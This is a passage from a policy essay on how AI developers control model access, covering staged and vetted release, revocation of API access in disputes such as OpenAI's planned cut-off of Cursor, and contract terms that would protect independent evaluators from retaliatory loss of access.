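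The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring for any open model that surpasses the best closed ones. Monitoring could warn people about misuse, but the developer couldn't stop it.

### Staged and vetted release

Developers have options between keeping a model to themselves and publishing its weights, such as widening access over time (a staged release) or limiting it to people who pass a check (a vetted release). The options differ mainly in what the developer can still withdraw.

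| Release | What the developer can withdraw | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, open to all customers | Accounts, features or the whole model | Outsiders can't study its internals |
| Hosted model, with some features for vetted users | The same, for each user | The developer decides who qualifies |
| Weights given to vetted holders under contract | The legal right to use them | A holder can keep or leak a copy |
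| Published weights | Nothing | The developer can't correct a mistake |

Staged release works differently for weights than for hosted models. OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in four sizes between February and November 2019. It could have stopped after any of them if it had seen serious misuse, but it couldn't have recalled the sizes already published.

OpenAI staged and vetted access to GPT-6 Astra when it released the model in September 2026. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy. The company first gave access to a limited set of organisations, then to paying customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI restricted the full cyber features to a small group of testers. If a tester misuses those features, OpenAI can close that account without affecting anyone else, but the tester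 will still know about any software flaws that Astra has already found.

Vetting therefore has to happen before any damage occurs, and its value depends on how good the checks are. Vetting also gives the developer power over who can study its model. A security researcher who has criticised the company might reasonably wonder whether her criticism affected her application.

### Revocation as leverage

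A company can also use the threat of revocation to influence a customer or competitor. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

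Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This exception is useful because it lets one company keep testing another's model for dangers during a commercial dispute.

OpenAI gave much longer notice when it decided to stop supplying Cursor, another coding tool. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, which gave Cursor 76 days, the maximum notice under the contract. Cursor would receive no new models in the meantime.

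OpenAI said it was cutting off Cursor because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Musk had admitted that xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models. Cutting off Cursor couldn't undo that training. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, so OpenAI could have lost the right to cancel if it had waited for evidence that SpaceX had misused its models.

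The threat to Cursor was limited. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI served only about 5% of Cursor's customers, and Anthropic promised more computing power to support Claude on Cursor. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts, although Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* noted that this wouldn't work for autocomplete or background agents.

OpenAI didn't cut Cursor off. On 12 November it extended access without a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement strengthens protections on the use of OpenAI's models and outputs, and that OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies. Grok Build also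 gets Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold.

The notice may have helped OpenAI obtain better terms, but outsiders can't tell how much SpaceX conceded. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, and Clubic points out that the new protections remain vague. Clubic also relays TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public.

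### Protecting evaluators from retaliation

An evaluator is in a weaker position than Cursor was. Cursor could offer its customers another company's models, but METR can study OpenAI's training records only at OpenAI. An evaluator knows she could lose this access, so a company may never need to threaten her.

Let *q* be the extra chance that publishing a critical finding costs her the access, *V* the value to her of that access, and *F* the value she puts on publishing the finding. She has a reason to soften it if:

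*qV* > *F*

With invented values of 0.3 for *q*, 100 for *V* and 20 for *F*, the expected loss is 30, which is more than *F*, so she is better off keeping quiet. If an appeals body reversed half of all retaliatory withdrawals, the expected loss would fall to 15 and she would do better to publish. Giving her enough notice to finish half of her remaining work would have the same effect, because she would have half as much to lose. She might publish out of integrity even without these protections, but a good contract shouldn't depend on that.

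The contract should distinguish suspension from termination. If someone steals an evaluator's password, for example, the company should be able to suspend the affected account within minutes, without a hearing. The suspension should lapse after perhaps three days unless someone outside the team under examination confirms the reason for it. If only one evaluator is under suspicion, her colleagues should keep their access and her organisation should be able to send a replacement.

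Termination needs much longer notice. Cursor's 76 days would be enough for many assessments, but not for a four-month project like Apollo's that had just begun. A better rule might be 60 days or the end of the current assessment, whichever is later. She should keep the same access throughout, including to new models within the agreed scope. Otherwise the company could keep the grant formally in force but withhold new models, as OpenAI initially planned to do with Cursor.

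The company should give written reasons for ending access, and these should come from a list both sides agreed on beforehand. The list could include theft, a serious security breach or repeated disclosure of confidential material, but not an unwelcome finding. The evaluator should be free to publish the reasons, with sensitive details removed. If the company ends the evaluator's access within six months of a critical report, it should have to show that it would have done so without the report.

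An appeal is useful only if independent people decide it quickly. A committee of the company's own board could hear it, though an outside arbitrator would be more convincing when the finding concerns the board. If the company suspends her during the appeal, it should preserve the records she was examining. She should keep the right to publish what she has already found, whatever the outcome.

Even with all these terms, a company could let the agreement expire and choose a more agreeable evaluator for its next model, because no contract can force it to sign another. For their access to be as secure as the European Commission's is under the AI Act, private evaluators would probably need a law that requires developers to admit them and lets someone other than the developer choose which ones.
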